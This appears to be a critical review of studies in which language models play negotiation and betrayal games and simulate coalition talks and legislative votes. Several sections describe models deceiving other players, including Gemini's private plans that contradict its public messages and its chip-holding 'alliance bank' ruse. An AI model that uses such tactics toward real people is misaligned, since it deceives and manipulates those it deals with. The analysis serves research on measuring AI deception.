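The deceptive player won the most games, but only three more than the player that asked for support. The latter was hardly more deceptive than the unmodified player and kept its word about as often. So a player could get most of the gain without deception, at least against these opponents. Breaking promises also seems to have been a small part of what the deceptive player did. Its deception rate quadrupled, but the share of commitments it kept fell by only eight percentage points. Its instruction was to persuade others that what helped it also helped them, which a player can do while keeping every promise.

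These gains depend on opponents that accept most offers unchanged. If all four players received the same instruction, each would still win one game in four on average.

### So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker is an older and harsher game. *So Long Sucker* (2024), a mathematical analysis of the game's final stages, reports that Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik developed it in 1950 to reflect Nash's and Shubik's belief that people are selfish. Four players each start with chips of their own colour and take turns placing chips on piles. A player who matches the colour of the chip below captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips has to beg for some or drop out, and the last player left wins.

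In January 2026, a researcher had Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B play 162 games, with 15,736 decisions in all. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, one of the write-ups, reports that the most successful model changed with the length of the game. In short games, with three chips each and about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67 percent and Gemini 9 percent. In games with seven chips and about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10 percent and Gemini 90 percent. The researcher concluded that deception increases with capability, and that simple tests therefore underestimate it.

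The full results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* make that conclusion doubtful. The models played some games in silence and could talk in others:

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
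| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The headline result is a comparison of short games without talking and long games with talking, so both length and communication differ. In silent games alone, Gemini still rises from 9 percent in short games to 70 percent in long ones, and persuasion can't explain that rise. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the length of the game.

The samples are also small. *SLS-Bench v1*, the researcher's later ranking, lists 43 short (three-chip) games and only 10 long (seven-chip) games, and the percentages imply the same numbers for each mode. In long games, Gemini won 7 of 10 without talking and 9 of 10 with it, a difference that could easily be luck. In short games, it won 4 of 43 without talking and 15 of 43 with it, which probably isn't luck. If talking helped Gemini deceive, the best evidence comes from the short, simple games, the opposite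 of what the researcher concluded.

Long games may simply reward a player that can follow the board. A reader who tried the game complained that Kimi K2 kept inventing facts about who held which chips, and the researcher agreed that it struggled to keep track. Because the same four models always played each other, one model's confusion raised the others' win rates. Gemini's 90 percent win rate was against these three opponents, and it might do much worse against stronger ones. *SLS-Bench v1* calls its ranking exploratory and proposes a second version, in which each model would face the same three reference opponents for at least 20 games per setting. This would make models comparable, but their scores would still depend on which opponents were chosen.

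### Did Gemini lie?

Much of the evidence for deception comes from counting phrases. The researcher counted 237 cases of what the write-ups call gaslighting by Gemini: "look at the board" (89), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). None of these phrases is deceptive in itself. A player who says "as promised" may have just kept a promise, and telling Kimi K2 that it was hallucinating would often have been accurate.

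The harness also gave models a tool for private thoughts, and the researcher counted 107 cases in which a private thought contradicted a public message. In one, Gemini planned to ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they could both win. This is much better evidence of a lie because it shows intention. But Apart Research's breakdown lists nine of the contradictions under GPT-OSS, which never used the private tool, so the count can't be entirely right. Kimi K2 also had 38 contradictions, nearly as many as Gemini's 41, but won none of the long talking games, so the contradictions alone don't explain Gemini's wins.

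Because GPT-OSS neglected the tool, the researcher said it was bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. An unused tool is weak evidence for that, since a model can work something out without recording it there.

Gemini's best-known trick was an "alliance bank". It offered to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping, said it would donate them back once the board was clear, and later announced that the bank had closed. According to the write-ups, Gemini never technically lied. It still betrayed its ally if it promised to return the chips without intending to.

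When four copies of Gemini played each other in 16 games, the bank disappeared. They took turns under what they called a "rotation", a word that appeared 377 times. The researcher infers that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits the weak. This is plausible, but the copies may also have settled on the same plan because they think alike, without judging anyone's strength. The nearly equal win rates add little evidence, since four copies of a model must average 25 percent.

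One reader of *So Long Sucker*, the researcher's post about the experiment, objected that a game can require betrayal without requiring deception. A player could openly offer to cooperate now and betray the partner later with a stated probability, then win by making better trades than everyone else. Skilled players might even learn never to lie early in the game and to disbelieve everyone at the end.

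The objection seems right, since leaving an ally is a betrayal only if it breaks a promise. Players of So Long Sucker must leave their allies, but only those who promised more than they could deliver have to betray them. The player in Cooperate to Compete that won more by asking for support fits this view. The reader's other point is harder to answer. If better players lied less, we couldn't tell whether they were more honest by disposition or had just found that nobody at their level believes lies.

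Longer games may not favour deceivers in other settings. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative researchers say* describes experiments with repeated games in which Gemini models did relatively worse over longer periods because their defections permanently destroyed opponents' trust. OpenAI's more forgiving models benefited from longer games. The difference may be that a victim can retaliate in the next round of a repeated game, while in So Long Sucker it may already be eliminated.

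### Games that assign the sides

In Patel's Blood on the Clocktower benchmark, the rules assign each player to a team. The evil players know each other, and one of them, the Demon, secretly kills someone each night. The good players don't know who is on their side. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and the good team wins if it executes the Demon in time. Patel ran 386 games to rank the models. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team.

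GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Elo ratings convert a difference in points, D, into an expected share of wins:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For D = 430, the power of ten is about 0.084, and 1/1.084 is about 0.92, so Astra should beat Opus 4.6 in about 92 percent of games, or about 12 wins for every loss. The ratings are fitted to many pairings, so the head-to-head record between these two may differ.

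The games contain some impressive teamwork. In one, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power worked even after death suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team executed the teammate, another good player's ability confirmed that he had been evil, and the Demon became the most trusted player at the table. In another game, an evil player who would inherit the Demon's role joined the crowd demanding the Demon's execution. She also got the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the good team lose at once, to agree that he should be executed next if the game went on. In the voting record alone, both plans would look like evil players turning on their own side.

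As in other games with assigned sides, these plans don't show how a model chooses or leaves a partner. Teammates win or lose together, so they already have every reason to keep their promises to each other. They are also copies of the same model, which may make it easy for them to predict each other. The plans also don't show whether Astra could run the same conspiracy with a Claude model, which is more relevant to agents from different developers.

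According to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's results, OpenAI's lead in the overall rating comes from the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. On the evil side, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are nearly equal, so the overall rating does not measure skill at lying either.

On Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, models with similar ratings can have different strengths. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro are rated 1747 and 1743, but Kimi wins 76 percent of its games as good and 74 percent as evil, while MiMo wins 88 percent as good and only 58 percent as evil. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains that each match consists of two games with the teams swapped, which is a fair design. But these two models have played only 34 and 26 matches, so their win rates are rough estimates.

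In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players start each mission by secretly choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors learn everyone's role and earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without the others catching them. The game applies the same rules in ten settings, including a hospital, an insurance company and a fantasy quest.

Over more than 1,000 games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 percent. The other ten models fell between 53 and 89 percent. The setting mattered a lot for some models. Under the same rules, Qwen2.5 cooperated in 12 percent of fantasy missions and 95 percent of insurance missions.

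Olson and colleagues correctly conclude that all the models willingly take on unethical roles, but the game rewards them for doing so. By the designers' calculation, a careful lone defector could expect to score 3 to 10 points more than a cooperator. Claude nonetheless ranked first in overall skill and Gemini second to last, so the theoretical advantage of defecting did not carry over to every model. The players also choose their roles before anyone has spoken. A defector abandons a common task, which is less serious than breaking a promise to a particular ally.

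### Choosing, keeping and leaving allies

Models seem to be better at working with allies than at choosing them. The clearest example comes from a second phase of the So Long Sucker project. The later edition of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that 605 people each finished a game against three models, and 88.4 percent of them won. The models had an obvious reason to unite against the human. Yet when a model captured a pile and could eliminate another player's pieces, it targeted a model 86 percent of the time. Choosing at random between the two other models and the human would have given about 67 percent.

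People started 6,047 sessions but didn't finish all of them, so those who finished may not be typical. Few of the people who quit had already lost, but some may have left because they were behind. Still, the targeting is hard to reconcile with any coalition against the strongest player. Using one model for all three opponents didn't help them much either, since people won 88 percent of 25 games against three copies of Gemini 3 Flash.

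In Clocktower, by contrast, copies of a model conspire very well. Those models are newer and stronger, which may fully explain the difference. But under Clocktower's rules, the evil players also learn who their allies are, while the models in So Long Sucker had to work that out for themselves. Running Astra in So Long Sucker against a strong human player would help to separate these two explanations.

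How agents leave their allies is the least clear. O'Neill and colleagues can count broken commitments, and the private thoughts in So Long Sucker sometimes reveal a plan to break one, but neither experiment distinguishes an alliance that expired from one that an agent betrayed. Researchers could tell the two apart if agents put end dates on their promises. An agent that promised peace for three turns would betray its ally by attacking on the second turn but not by attacking on the fourth.

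## Can agents negotiate a party coalition as real parties do?

Parties that form a government together usually write down what they have agreed. Researchers can therefore compare simulated coalition talks with a real document, which they cannot do with any war game. Van Mulders and colleagues make this comparison for the government that took office in October 2019 in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Its three parties were N-VA (Flemish nationalists, 35 seats), CD&V (Christian democrats, 19 seats) and Open Vld (liberals, 16 seats). Together they held 70 of the 124 seats in the regional parliament.

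The real parties took 127 days to form a government, a record for Flanders. The Brussels Times reported in *New Flemish government emerges after marathon negotiations* that the talks stalled over whether the far-right Vlaams Belang, by then the second-largest party, might join. N-VA's leader, Bart De Wever, then wrote a document as the basis for negotiations and sent it to the liberals and Christian democrats but not to Vlaams Belang, according to VRT News' *De Wever sends document that will form the basis for negotiations*. The simulation begins after that point, so it can test how agents bargain over a text but not how they choose allies.

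### Three partisans from one model

Van Mulders and colleagues first split each party's 2019 manifesto into passages. They use simple rules to divide the text at headings and numbered sections. Where there is no heading, they use Gemma-3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, to classify whether the next block continues the same topic.

Gemma-3 then turns each passage into training examples, each with a question that a citizen might ask and two answers. The first answer gives the manifesto's policy in the party's own voice ("we will..."). The second is also well written, but it argues from an opposing ideology or avoids taking a position.

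The researchers use these examples to train one version of Gemma-3 for each party, in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to produce the party's answer. Direct preference optimization then uses both answers to make the party's answer more likely relative to the other one.

Van Mulders and colleagues consider the second stage necessary because the first only adds a partisan style to a model that still tends toward neutrality. They argue that such a model reverts to neutral, encyclopedic answers when an opponent presses it. They also cite research in which debating agents silently adopted the majority's answer. A party agent with this tendency would give up its demands before being offered anything in return, and the resulting agreement would show little about whether the parties were compatible.

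The argument is plausible, but Van Mulders and colleagues have not yet compared their agents with untuned ones given only a partisan prompt. That comparison matters because prompts alone can change behaviour a lot, as they did in Cooperate to Compete.

The tuned agents negotiate 22 topics, from education to animal welfare. Before speaking, each agent searches its own party's manifesto and receives up to five relevant passages as limits it has to respect. It then states its red lines, points out shared aims and proposes compromises. A formateur writes an interim draft and revises it over four rounds. Van Mulders and colleagues chose four because more rounds added little in preliminary runs.

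The formateur is the N-VA model prompted to act as a neutral broker. It both writes the agreement and judges whether the parties have reached a balanced consensus.

### Seats and bargaining power

To give the parties realistic weight, the formateur receives their Banzhaf power indices, which measure how often each party's votes decide the outcome. The calculation starts with every combination of parties that has enough seats to win. A party is critical to a combination if the others would lose without it. Its index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all parties.

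Suppose parties A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 seats, and a majority takes 51.

| Winning combination | Seats | Critical parties |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75 | A and B |
| A and C | 65 | A and C |
| B and C | 60 | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | None |

Each party holds two of the six critical positions, so each has an index of one third. A has 15 more seats than C but no more power, because any two parties can govern without the third.

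For the Flemish parties, the result depends on whether one counts seats in the full parliament or only those in the coalition. A majority in the full parliament takes 63 seats, and no two of the three partners have that many. If no other partners are available, the coalition needs all three, and each has an index of one third. Within the coalition's own 70 seats, a majority is 36. N-VA reaches it with either partner, while CD&V and Open Vld together have 35. N-VA then holds three of the five critical positions, or 60 percent, and the others have 20 percent each. A formateur should therefore treat the parties as equals under the first count but strongly favour N-VA under the second.

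The index also treats all combinations as equally likely, whether or not the parties would ever work together.

### Tracing each clause

To find out which party shaped the agreement, Van Mulders and colleagues have a second model, Qwen3.6, compare each clause of the final text with the manifesto passages that the agents retrieved and with the parties' opening statements. Qwen3.6 puts each clause in one of five classes, and the class determines how many points the clause adds to a party's influence score. It also grades whether the clause appears fully, partly or not at all in the real 2019 agreement.

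| Class | Where the clause came from | Points | Share of clauses | Fully or partly in the real agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A manifesto promise that survived intact | 3 | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| Diluted | A manifesto promise that was weaker by the end | 2 | 13.7% | 46.8% |
| Synthesized | Competing manifesto demands, combined into something new | 1 for each party named | 13.7% | 58.9% |
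| Pipeline artefact | An opening statement, with no basis in the retrieved passages | 0 | 6.8% | 40.8% |
| Orphan | Neither a manifesto passage nor an opening statement | 0 | 22.1% | 24.6% |

A guarantee against forced school mergers, for example, is a direct clause because it appears word for word in N-VA's manifesto. A target of spending 1.15 percent of national product on education is an orphan, which the model made up during the talks.

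An invented agreement with six clauses shows how the score works. Two are direct clauses from N-VA, two are diluted clauses from CD&V, one combines demands from CD&V and Open Vld, and one is an orphan.

- N-VA: 3 + 3 = 6 points, or 50 percent
- CD&V: 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points, or 42 percent
- Open Vld: 1 point, or 8 percent

In three runs of the full simulation, an average of 57.4 percent of the clauses were direct or diluted manifesto promises, and 28.9 percent were artefacts or orphans. N-VA had 40.0 percent of the influence, CD&V 31.8 percent and Open Vld 28.2 percent, and the parties ranked in that order in every run. Overall, 45.8 percent of the clauses at least partially matched the real agreement.

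So many orphans are a poor result for a system meant to keep every agent strictly within its manifesto. Retrieval may keep the party agents close to their programmes, but it doesn't stop invented details from entering the final text.

The pipeline artefacts may be less of a problem than they sound, since they match the real agreement almost as often as diluted promises do. One possible reason is that the agents were trained on their whole manifesto but retrieve at most five passages at a time. An agent could state a real promise from memory, and the tracing would count it as an artefact because the search had not returned the passage containing it.

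The sample is also smaller than it looks. Van Mulders and colleagues report an average of 876 classified clauses per run, including 383 direct ones. At 3 points each, the direct clauses alone would be worth about 1,150 points, but the three parties' scores add up to only about 860. Qwen3.6 labelled every run twice, so the 876 probably combines both passes, and a run has closer to 440 clauses. The published margins of error are too narrow because they count all 2,629 classified clauses from the three runs as separate observations.

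### Did N-VA win because it wrote the draft?

N-VA's first place is hard to interpret because the formateur had been trained to prefer N-VA's answers to those of its opponents. An instruction to be neutral may not cancel that training. N-VA would probably come first whether the formateur favoured it or weighed the parties' seats fairly. Repeating the simulation doesn't show which happened, since the same formateur wrote the draft each time.

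Van Mulders and colleagues tuned the formateur on N-VA, the largest party, because in early tests an untuned formateur favoured moderate parties even when given the power indices, while one tuned on the largest party kept a balance that matched the indices. N-VA also led the real negotiations and wrote the opening document, so some advantage for its side is realistic. But we don't know how large that advantage is in the simulation. Repeating the talks with formateurs tuned on CD&V and Open Vld, and keeping everything else the same, would test this. If N-VA still got about 40 percent, its win would be much more convincing.

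The points system also helps N-VA, which gets about three quarters of its score from direct clauses. Van Mulders and colleagues note that any weights that fall from direct to diluted to synthesized would keep the clauses in the same order of influence, but such weights can still change how the parties rank. In the example with six clauses, weights of 3, 2.5 and 2 would put CD&V ahead of N-VA, 7 points to 6. Van Mulders and colleagues leave testing other weights for later.

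The score also gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on education, so a party whose demands end up as many small clauses gets more points than a party with a single large reform.

It isn't clear what the right shares would be, either. N-VA's 40.0 percent is well below its half of the coalition's seats but closer to its share of the ministers. BRF, a Belgian broadcaster, reported that CD&V secured three posts and Open Vld two, and N-VA had four. That is 44 percent for N-VA, 33 for CD&V and 22 for Open Vld, fairly close to the simulated shares. But the agents never negotiated over posts, and a party may accept fewer ministers in exchange for more of its programme, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

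### What a match with the real agreement is worth

Of all clauses, 45.8 percent had at least a partial match, but only 9.9 percent had a full match. Most of the partial matches contained the right commitment plus a made-up budget, deadline or institution. Match rates were lowest for topics full of numbers. In finance and budget, 28 percent of clauses had at least a partial match, compared with 75 percent in education.

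A few clauses contradict the real agreement. One would strengthen Unia, Belgium's equality body, whereas the real government planned to wind down its involvement. Van Mulders and colleagues describe these contradictions as a subset of the partial matches but also say that their scheme records them as absent. If some were counted as partial matches, the 45.8 percent includes clauses that are the opposite of what the parties agreed.

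*Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough estimate of how many clauses would match without any negotiation. It compared manifestos with coalition agreements from six European countries between 2011 and 2013, using GPT-4 to label each manifesto sentence as included, partly included or not included. Of the 18,759 sentences in the dataset, POLCA, about 59 percent were at least partly included. The share ranged from 21 percent for a small Portuguese party to 78 percent for Irish Labour.

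So a program that copied sentences from the manifestos might match a real agreement about as often as the simulation does. The comparison is loose, because the countries, units of text and labelling models differ. Van Mulders and colleagues could make a much better comparison by checking how often the Flemish manifesto promises that their simulation dropped appear in the real agreement. If they appear as often as the promises it kept, the simulated negotiation does not help predict which promises survive.

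This also weakens one of Van Mulders and colleagues' main findings, that clauses traceable to a manifesto are more likely to match the real agreement. The real parties started from the same manifestos, so we would expect such matches even if the simulated talks were quite unlike the real ones. Tracing clauses to manifestos may still be useful for spotting invented ones.

Moghimifar and colleagues tested the value of negotiation more directly. In their simulation, two party agents discuss manifesto sentences one at a time. For up to three rounds, an agent can support the sentence, oppose it, propose a new wording, or give way on an earlier sentence in return for support on this one. Between rounds, the agents receive a critique of their performance. The simulation then predicts whether the real agreement included the sentence.

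They compared this with simply asking the same model, GPT-3.5, whether the sentence would be in the agreement. They scored both methods by macro F1, which averages performance over the three labels and has a maximum of 100. Averaged over the 12 parties, negotiation scored 46.5 and the simple question 45.7. Negotiation did better for seven parties and worse for five. Part of the agents' feedback depended on how well their results matched the real agreement, which gave negotiation an advantage. Moghimifar and colleagues conclude that the simple question performs worse because it misses the dynamics of negotiation, but a difference of 0.8 points is weak support for that.

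GPT-3.5 is long outdated, and better models might gain more from talking. But nobody has shown this for coalition agreements, and Van Mulders and colleagues did not test the simple question for comparison.

### Could the model have remembered the answer?

The Flemish government published its 2019 agreement online years before Google released Gemma-3, so the model may have been trained on the text it was supposed to reach through negotiation.

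The orphans, clauses without a source in the talks, are some evidence that the formateur was not simply copying the real agreement from memory. If it had been, many of them should match that agreement. Only 4 percent match fully and about 21 percent partly, and sensible guesses about Flemish politics could produce that many matches.

A subtler kind of leakage would not show up there. The formateur might keep a manifesto promise because the model's training data included some trace of the real government adopting it. The tracing would label that clause as direct, and the match would look like successful negotiation. Van Mulders and colleagues suggest rerunning the simulation with other manifestos, such as those from 2024, or with coalitions that never formed. An election held after the model's training ended would be a cleaner test.

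The simulation's designers also supplied part of the answer by taking the 22 topics from the real agreement, whereas the negotiators in 2019 had to work out what the agreement would cover.

All of these results depend on Qwen3.6, which assigned both the classes and the matches with the real agreement. If it tends to link texts that share a topic, it will overcount both manifesto promises and matches. Its two passes over each run gave very similar match rates, but it could be consistent without being accurate. Qwen3.6 writes a justification for every label, so readers can look up doubtful cases. Van Mulders and colleagues have not yet checked a sample of the labels against those of human experts. POLCA has the same weakness, since nobody checked GPT-4's labels by hand.

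### Do models favour the largest party?

*PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked its AI judge more thoroughly. The team collected 2,225 records from the European Parliament, each with the debate, the resolution and the votes. A model reads the positions of two, four or six parties and drafts a resolution meant to pass. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then estimates how many members of each party would vote for it.

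On about 41,800 real votes, these estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with how the parties voted. Twenty people also rated 100 drafts written by models, and the judge's ratings differed from theirs by an average of 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 9. The judge is good enough for comparing models over many drafts, but it could easily get a close vote wrong.

Zhang and colleagues assign the seats at random. In their example, the largest party has 50 percent of the seats and the others have 20, 20 and 10 percent. A draft is supported by half of the largest party's members and by 90, 70 and 30 percent of the other parties' members, in the same order. Total support is 25 + 18 + 14 + 3 = 60 percent, which is enough for a simple majority but not for a two-thirds majority.

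To see how much skill drafting takes, they also tried two crude methods, copying a random party's position and copying the largest party's position. The table shows the percentage of drafts that passed.

| Method or model | Simple majority, 2 parties | Simple majority, 6 parties | Two thirds, 2 parties | Two thirds, 6 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random party | 56 | 56 | 29 | 14 |
| Copy the largest party | 80 | 73 | 45 | 28 |
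| Qwen2.5-72B | 76 | 88 | 40 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 92 | 51 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87 | 93 | 52 | 63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88 | 90 | 53 | 58 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models rely on the largest party and cannot unite smaller ones. Their main evidence is the ratio of the largest party's contribution to that of the other parties, which was 0.91 to 0.95 for drafts that passed and 0.58 to 0.67 for drafts that failed.

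But a large party's votes matter more whoever writes the draft. In the example with four parties, a draft can't win two thirds of the vote unless more than a third of the largest party's members support it, even if everyone else votes for it. Successful drafts will therefore tend to have the largest party's support even when the drafter has no bias. The pass rates also suggest that the models do more than please one party. With six parties and a two-thirds requirement, GPT-4o gets more than twice as many drafts passed as the method that copies the largest party. A fairer test would use only cases in which the smaller parties could win without the largest, and count how often a model finds that majority.

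The evidence that some parties do badly is stronger. In a separate task, the models had to make the least satisfied party as satisfied as possible. With six parties, GPT-4o achieved an average score of 3.4 out of 9 for that party, so only about a third of its members would have voted for the draft.

Zhang and colleagues also found that parties that usually vote in favour in the real parliament did well in the simulation, even though their seats were assigned at random. They interpret this as a real-world bias in the models. It could also mean that centrist parties are easier to satisfy, since a compromise between extremes tends to land near them. Zhang and colleagues note that the pattern disappears when the draft is a random party's position. That makes a fault in the judge less likely, but because such a draft isn't a compromise, the result doesn't rule out the centrist explanation.

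Van Mulders and colleagues cite this work as evidence that untuned models favour dominant parties, which is one of their reasons for tuning. But their own untuned formateur had a different bias, towards moderate parties. Tuning it on N-VA may correct that bias, but it would worsen any bias towards the largest party.

### Compromises that a party can refuse

The agents in Digital Pantheon can't leave the talks. They state red lines, but the formateur decides whether the result is acceptable to everyone. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) instead gives each agent a rule for accepting or rejecting proposals. Each agent has an ideal text and, in the basic version, accepts a proposal only if it is closer to that text than the status quo is.

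To measure how close sentences are in meaning, a program turns each one into 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Every agent starts as a coalition of one. A mediator picks two coalitions, and GPT-3.5 writes ten sentences that combine their texts. The mediator proposes the sentence closest to the average of the two texts, weighted by coalition size. Agents that accept form a new coalition around that sentence, and the process ends when a coalition has a majority.

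In an example with three agents, B's ideal is 6 units from the status quo and C's is 8. The mediator finds a text 1 unit from both ideals. Both agents accept, and because two of three is a majority, the process stops without consulting A. A's ideal is 9 units from the status quo and 3 from B's, so it is at most 4 from the compromise, and A would have accepted too. The procedure finds a majority quickly but doesn't check whether more agents would agree.

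In simulations, mediators that chose among ten sentences needed about five proposals on average. A mediator that asked GPT-3.5 for only one sentence needed 7.5, and one that proposed random sentences needed about 42. So most of the benefit comes from having GPT-3.5 combine the two texts, and generating several candidates adds a little.

These agents are much easier to please than real parties. Their ideals are sentences of at most 15 words on how to deal with global warming, all written by GPT-3.5, and even random proposals eventually won a majority. The mediator also has access to every agent's ideal, while a real party may exaggerate its demands to move the average toward its position. Similar wording can also be misleading, because a proposal to raise a carbon tax and one to abolish it may get similar numbers.

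Stricter rules made agreement harder. Briman and colleagues also tried a form of coalition discipline, in which an agent may move to a new coalition only if enough fellow members approve the proposal. When they combined this with agents that never accept anything worse than the status quo, some runs had not reached a majority after 10,000 proposals.

A simulation of party talks could let each party agent leave, as real parties can, if the draft agreement is worse than what it expects if the talks fail. In 2019, N-VA's alternatives may have included Vlaams Belang, which had met De Wever several times before the three-party talks began, as VRT News reported in *Liberals and Christian democrats agree to start negotiations*. Researchers could run the talks with and without that alternative and see whether CD&V and Open Vld concede more when N-VA has it.

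## Do simulated legislators vote in blocs, and for what reason?

In simulated parliaments, agents from the same party usually vote together, but the reasons can differ. The model may be predicting how a known politician would vote, the prompt may tell the agent to follow its party, or the agents may have bargained and agreed to support each other. Only bargaining forms a coalition, and researchers have studied it far less than prediction.

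### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had models with no special training for the task predict 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 major proposals in 2024. For each vote, the prompt gave the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (the alliance of national parties that the member sits with). It also included the speeches in which the groups' representatives explained their positions, shuffled and with names and parties removed. The model then gave its reasoning and answered "for", "against" or "abstention".

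The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 combines precision (for example, the share of the model's "against" answers that were right) with recall (the share of real "against" votes that the model found). The weighted score averages F1 over the three answers according to how common each one is. About 77 percent of the real votes were "for", so a program that always answers "for" would score 0.666.

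Kreutner and colleagues also tested a rule close to "vote with your group". A program classified each group's speech as for or against the proposal and assigned that position to all the group's members. The rule scored 0.755 or 0.762, depending on the program, about three quarters of the way from "always for" to the best model. The comparison isn't quite even, because the rule used the identity of each speaker's group, which the prompts hid from the model, but defaulted to "for" when a member had no group.

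| European group | Best model | Follow the group's speaker | Always "for" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.901 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.804 | 0.823 | 0.762 |
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.615 | 0.521 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.283 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.454 | 0.135 |

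Kreutner and colleagues point out that the model predicted progressive and centrist groups best and groups at the political edges worst. But the liberals nearly always vote in favour, and the model predicted their votes no better than a rule of always guessing "for". It improved on that rule most for the groups it predicted least accurately. The model never predicted abstention as a group's majority position, although Identity and Democracy often abstained. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that opposition parties abstain for strategic reasons that the simulation leaves out.

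The simulated members voted in slightly tighter blocs than the real ones, though no persona was given information about the others' votes. The blocs probably formed because members of the same party had similar descriptions. A smaller Llama model scored 0.681 when given only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full description.

Kreutner and colleagues had Llama rewrite each speech to argue the opposite. The score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753 (in a version without written reasoning). Personas from the far left and far right voted against proposals significantly more often, while those from the centre hardly changed. Without any persona, the model's votes in favour fell from 43 of the 47 proposals to 32, so the centrist descriptions did keep its votes stable. A direct test of whether an agent follows its party would instead reverse the party's instructions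 or swap the agent's party label.

Kreutner and colleagues conclude that models can't consistently represent politicians whose views differ from their own leanings. That may be right, but an agent that changes its vote isn't always failing at role-play, because the speeches were also the agents' main source of information about the proposals, and a real politician might vote differently on a proposal that sounded worse.

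### Votes in the US House and the Security Council

Li, Gong and Jiang (2024) had earlier reported even better predictions for the United States in *Political Actor Agent*. They gave agents the profiles of 432 members of the House of Representatives, including party, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The agents for party leaders and other influential members voted first, and the remaining agents saw those votes before casting their own.

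With GPT-4o-mini, the system predicted 91.8 percent of votes correctly when a fifth of the data was available for training or profiles, compared with 86.5 percent for the best older method. With three fifths of the data, the system predicted 92.1 percent correctly and the best older method 91.7 percent.

The comparison leaves out the simple rule of voting with one's party. American representatives mostly do so, which means this rule might come close to the system's 91.8 percent accuracy. The system also depends heavily on party cues. Its accuracy fell to 82.9 percent without the members' personal information, which includes their party, and to 80.7 percent when agents could not see the leaders' votes. Swapping the names of members with different views reduced accuracy only to 90.1 percent, so the model probably relied little on memorized information about individuals.

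The simple rule "always in favour" does even better on votes in the United Nations Security Council, at least by ordinary accuracy. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, built a test called UNBench from the Council's records between 1994 and 2024. In one task, a model votes on a draft resolution as a country's representative. The data contain 17,020 votes in favour, 391 abstentions and 16 votes against, so the rule is right about 98 percent of the time.

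Liang and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions over the three kinds of vote. Always predicting a vote in favour would score 0.333, and GPT-4o scored 0.823, so it must have identified many of the rare abstentions and votes against. But there were at most 16 votes against, so a single correct or incorrect prediction among them changes the score by two percentage points or more. Most of the votes were public before GPT-4o's release, so it may have memorised some of them.

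Another UNBench task is more relevant to alliances. The model gets a draft by one country and has to pick the country that co-sponsored it. GPT-4o was right 73 percent of the time with two options and 46 percent with five, compared with 50 and 20 percent for guessing. The model evidently has some information about which countries work together, but the task didn't require it to win anyone's support.

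### Incentives written into a simulated parliament

In *PoliticalSim*, agents take invented bills through a full legislative process. A committee can stop, shrink or expand a bill, and a government bureau negotiates its budget. Interest groups brief legislators and offer them campaign money. Legislators then state a position, read eight statements by other members and vote.

Most of the reasons for voting as a bloc come from the prompts. Members elected from a party list are told that they owe their seat to the party and should follow its line unless there is an overwhelming reason not to. Members elected in a district are told that the party line matters, but "when the two conflict, your district comes first". The four models tested are fairly small, with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

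| Model | List members' votes that followed the party | District members' votes that put the district first in a conflict | Members who switched sides after the debate | Bills enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 6% | 1.5% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 29% | 4.2% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 43% | 5.2% | 68% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99% | 54% | 5.1% | 52% |

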